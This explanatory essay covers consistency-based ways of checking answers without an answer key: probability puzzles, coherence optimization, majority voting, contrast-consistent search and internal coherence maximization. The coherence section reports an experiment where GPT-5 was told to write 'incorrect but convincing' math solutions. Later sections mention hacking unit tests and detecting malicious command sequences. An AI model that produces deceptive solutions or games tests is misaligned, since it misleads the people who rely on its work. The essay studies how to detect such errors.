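The three cases are not equally likely, because heads on the first toss has a probability of 1/2 and the other two cases have 1/4 each. One more question can expose this mistake, because if the cases were equally likely, the first toss would land heads only a third of the time, which contradicts the claim that the coin is fair.

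The same kind of counting error is harder to catch when it involves children. Suppose someone assumes that a family with two children is equally likely to have two boys, two girls, or one of each.

| Question | This count | If births are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Are both children boys? | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Is at least one a boy? | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Are both boys, if a parent confirms that at least one is? | 1/2 | 1/3 |
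| Is the older child a boy? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Is the younger child a boy, if the older one is? | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The product rule holds, because 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. In the earlier beagle example, an answer of one half failed this rule only because the solver accepted that the probability of two males was 1/4. Checking the probability that the older child is a boy doesn't expose the error either. If the older child is the boy in half of the mixed families, that probability is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, which is correct.

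The last row is coherent, though it looks strange because it makes the second child's sex depend on the first's. The count would be exactly right in a country where a third of all two-child families had identical twins, because the probability of two boys would then be 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3.

Few people who make this count would carry it through to the last row. Most would probably say that the younger child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl regardless of the older child's sex, and a check would then catch the inconsistency. The general argument applies only to people who work out every answer from the same wrong model.

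### Using the text as a constraint

Checking two models against the text of the problem can show which one is right. If the problem states that the host never reveals the car, a solver who gives that event a one-third chance has contradicted it. If it states that births are independent and that boys and girls are equally likely, a model that gives two boys in two births any probability other than 1/4 contradicts it too.

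A consistency check can catch a wrong answer only if the text states the assumption that the answer contradicts. Di Lavore and colleagues' version of Monty Hall states that the host chooses a door that is neither the player's nor the one with the car. In Grünwald and Halpern's version, the host knows what is behind each door and opens door 3, "which has a goat". This wording doesn't rule out that he would have opened door 3 whatever was behind it. The mention of his knowledge is a strong hint that he wouldn't have, but a reader who misses it hasn't contradicted anything in the text.

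Specialists also disagree about what a problem's text implies. According to *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls* (2014), Rosenthal misidentified the crucial assumption, and his banana-peel problem is logically equivalent to the original. The paper offers a rewritten version in which the odds are even. Di Lavore and colleagues accept Rosenthal's answer of one half for the banana-peel problem. Their reading seems more natural, since an accident could have revealed the car. But a checker who took the other side would mark one half as an error, and the arithmetic would not settle the dispute. If the solver and the checker misread the text in the same way, the check passes.

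### Asking more questions

Asking more questions exposes answers that no single model could produce. Grünwald and Halpern discuss the case of Judy Benjamin, who is lost in a region with a Blue half and a Red half, each divided into a headquarters area and a second area. She is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. Before her radio fails, headquarters tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area.

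One well-known method, called minimum relative entropy, picks the new probabilities that agree with the message and differ as little as possible from the old ones. It raises the chance that Judy is in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.53. That number isn't obviously wrong, but the method raises the chance for any uneven odds headquarters gives, such as 1 to 3 or 10 to 1. If Judy knows that she will hear a message of this kind, her chances of being in Blue after the possible messages have to average 0.5, so uneven odds can't always raise them. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof that no model, however detailed, would give the method's answers by ordinary conditioning.

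Asking more questions won't expose the solver who assumes an accidental host. That solver can answer any question about the car and the doors by counting the six cases, and the answers will all be consistent with each other. A tester might still catch the error by asking how often the host reveals the car. The solver would answer "a third of the time", and the tester would object only if they knew that the host on the show never reveals it.

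Observations are far more effective at catching these errors. If the host opened doors at random, the chance of ten shows in a row without revealing the car would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 percent. In 100 two-child families, we would expect about 33 mixed pairs if two boys, two girls and one of each were equally likely, and about 50 if births are independent. But a consistency check can't use these observations, because they are labels.

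### Is the truth more coherent than error?

A more hopeful reply is that true beliefs always fit together, while a false one eventually conflicts with something. If so, the largest set of beliefs that fit together should be mostly true.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical theory to explain how language models can become more accurate by making their own answers fit together, without an answer key. They treat coherence as a matter of degree. They measure it by the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict a huge amount of text, gives to the whole set of answers.

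In their example, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to someone using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It gives 0.175 to each of the four combinations that pair mustard or some other sauce on the burger with ketchup or some other sauce on the fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, even though on each food separately, mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3 and each alternative has 0.35.

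All five combinations are coherent in the ordinary sense. The pretrained model alone determines which one the method selects, and Qiu and colleagues agree that the supervision comes from that model. They consider the objection that their method might settle on a conspiracy theory, and reply that pretraining has already made most such theories improbable. They leave open whether it has done so thoroughly enough to single out one set of answers. They also suggest replacing the pretrained model with a different one to favor answers that are easy to read or that reflect certain values, which would make the same procedure select for something other than truth.

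This dependence is a concern for intuitive errors. People who make these errors also write text, and a model trained on it may assign the wrong answers a fairly high probability. The risk is probably greater for errors that nobody has explained in print, since the text about a famous puzzle also includes many explanations of the right answer.

The paper's main theorem gives only a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. This limit is highest when the pretrained model is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues warn that the theorem doesn't show that their method beats the alternatives.

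Their experiments offer some support for the hopeful view. In one, GPT-5 wrote solutions to groups of about five related math problems, either honestly or with instructions to be "incorrect but convincing". A very small model assigned the deceptive solutions a higher probability than the honest ones when it judged each solution separately. But when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group raised each other's probability, the honest groups scored higher. Improvised deceptive solutions therefore seem to be less consistent with each other than honest ones. The test would be harder if the deceptive solutions all followed from one wrong theory, as the answers about the accidental host do.

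In another experiment, a small Llama model repeatedly answered 100 grade-school math problems, using its own earlier answers as examples. With the best setting, its accuracy rose from 24.9 percent to 35.6 percent after 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. Accuracy on separate problems also rose, from about 30 percent to 40 percent. The best round of each run averaged 45.9 percent and came about halfway through. That peak is partly luck because it is the best of 40 noisy results, but the researchers also saw signs that pushing coherence too far did harm. They recommend stopping when accuracy starts to decline, but detecting that decline requires an answer key.

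### Training on the majority answer

The simplest way to label data by consistency is to ask a model the same question many times and keep its most common answer. This removes random errors. But if the model usually gives the same wrong answer, more samples make that answer more likely to win. A wrong answer that comes up 60 percent of the time wins a majority vote about 75 percent of the time with 11 samples and about 98 percent of the time with 101.

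Training on these labels can make such errors permanent while overall accuracy improves. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with two possible answers each, and training succeeds in making it always give its majority answer:

| Questions | Right before training | Right after training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 on which it is usually right | 70% | 100% |
| 30 on which it is usually wrong | 30% | 0% |
| All 100 | 58% | 70% |

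Before training, the model's answers to the 30 hard questions varied, so a tester could at least tell that something might be wrong. After training, its answers to all 30 are wrong but consistent.

Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge each item ten times, kept the majority verdict, and trained a Llama model on these labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model reached 81.9 percent accuracy, compared with 92.0 percent when trained on the correct labels. On grade-school math, the figures were 75.1 and 78.1 percent. We would expect a larger gap on misconceptions if errors that GPT-4o makes consistently survive the vote. But the researchers didn't measure which errors GPT-4o repeated, or whether training made them more frequent, so the result doesn't show that this happened.

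### Contrast-consistent search

Another method looks for consistency inside the model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which starts by writing each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The researchers feed both versions to a language model and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes the text. A simple classifier called a probe turns the activations into two probabilities, p₊ that "Yes" is right and p₋ that "No" is right. The probe sees no correct answers. It learns by making this quantity as small as possible:

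(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is the complement rule. The second penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything, which would otherwise satisfy the rule. The paper's premise is that truth has this structure and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that probes for arbitrary features can also have zero loss. For example, suppose a probe gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are zero for every question, so the probe is perfectly consistent even though it only detects whether the question mentions an animal.

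A probe that gets every answer backward also scores zero, so even when the method finds truth, it doesn't establish which of the two directions means "true". Wen and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues both tested the method using whichever direction scored better against the answer key.

The proof shows that the formula does not favor truth, but probes might still find truth in practice if it were the easiest feature to find in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments and found that in some settings the probes picked up a different prominent feature. They expect later unsupervised methods to have similar trouble, for example in distinguishing a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is simulating.

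### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues designed internal coherence maximization to overcome this problem. A pretrained model labels a set of claims as true or false, starting with a few random labels and adding or revising one at a time. The algorithm favors labels that the model can predict from all the other labels and that don't break simple logical rules, such as "two different answers to a problem can't both be right".

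Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four items. The logical rules require opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four ways. The labels are more predictable when honesty and correct code get the same one, which favors two of those four, each the reverse of the other. The algorithm chooses the sensible one because the pretrained model already rates honesty and correct code as more harmless.

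The method works well when the model has the right concept. The table compares it with the other two methods. The last column shows accuracy at judging which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless.

| Method | Grade-school math | TruthfulQA | Chatbot responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% (labels from human raters) |
| Internal coherence maximization | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
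| Training on GPT-4o's majority verdicts | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues credit most of this success to predictability. When they removed the logical rules, the best results often stayed the same, but the algorithm more often ended up giving every claim the same label.

They also built a task that the method was bound to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, then asked the model which poem was better. Its labels were no more accurate than guessing. The model used other criteria to judge the poems, and labels based on those criteria would be just as consistent as labels based on mentions of the sun.

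Models trained on the method's labels did better than models trained on equally accurate labels with random mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the method's labels are closer to the model's own understanding. If they are right, the mistakes in those labels would also seem natural to the model, and having the same model check them would probably not help much.

### Three harder tests

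Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets are too easy for methods like these, and they built harder ones. They didn't test internal coherence maximization. In the closest method they tested, a model relabels examples several times, using its previous labels as a guide. Earlier research had found the two methods' labels to be about equally accurate.

Their first test adds a distraction to a task in which the model sees two solutions to a math problem, one right and one wrong, and judges which is better. In one version, the problem also mentions that a professor gave a certain answer, which matches one of the two solutions at random. Always agreeing with the professor would satisfy every logical rule but be right only half the time. Adding the professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy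 by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different verb tense changed it by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion is more prominent to the model.

The same pattern appeared with statements by politicians and others, taken from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The one exception was a method that combined the results of many probes.

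The second test adds questions that have no correct answer by mixing political opinions with math solutions. The researchers hoped the methods would be confident about the math and unsure about the opinions. Some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80 percent of the time, but all of them were roughly as confident about the opinions as about the math.

The third test was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, after training on data in which 99 or 100 percent of the examples were safe. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 50 percent. A probe trained on correctly labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 87 percent with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one. No other method scored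 above 75 percent with either model.
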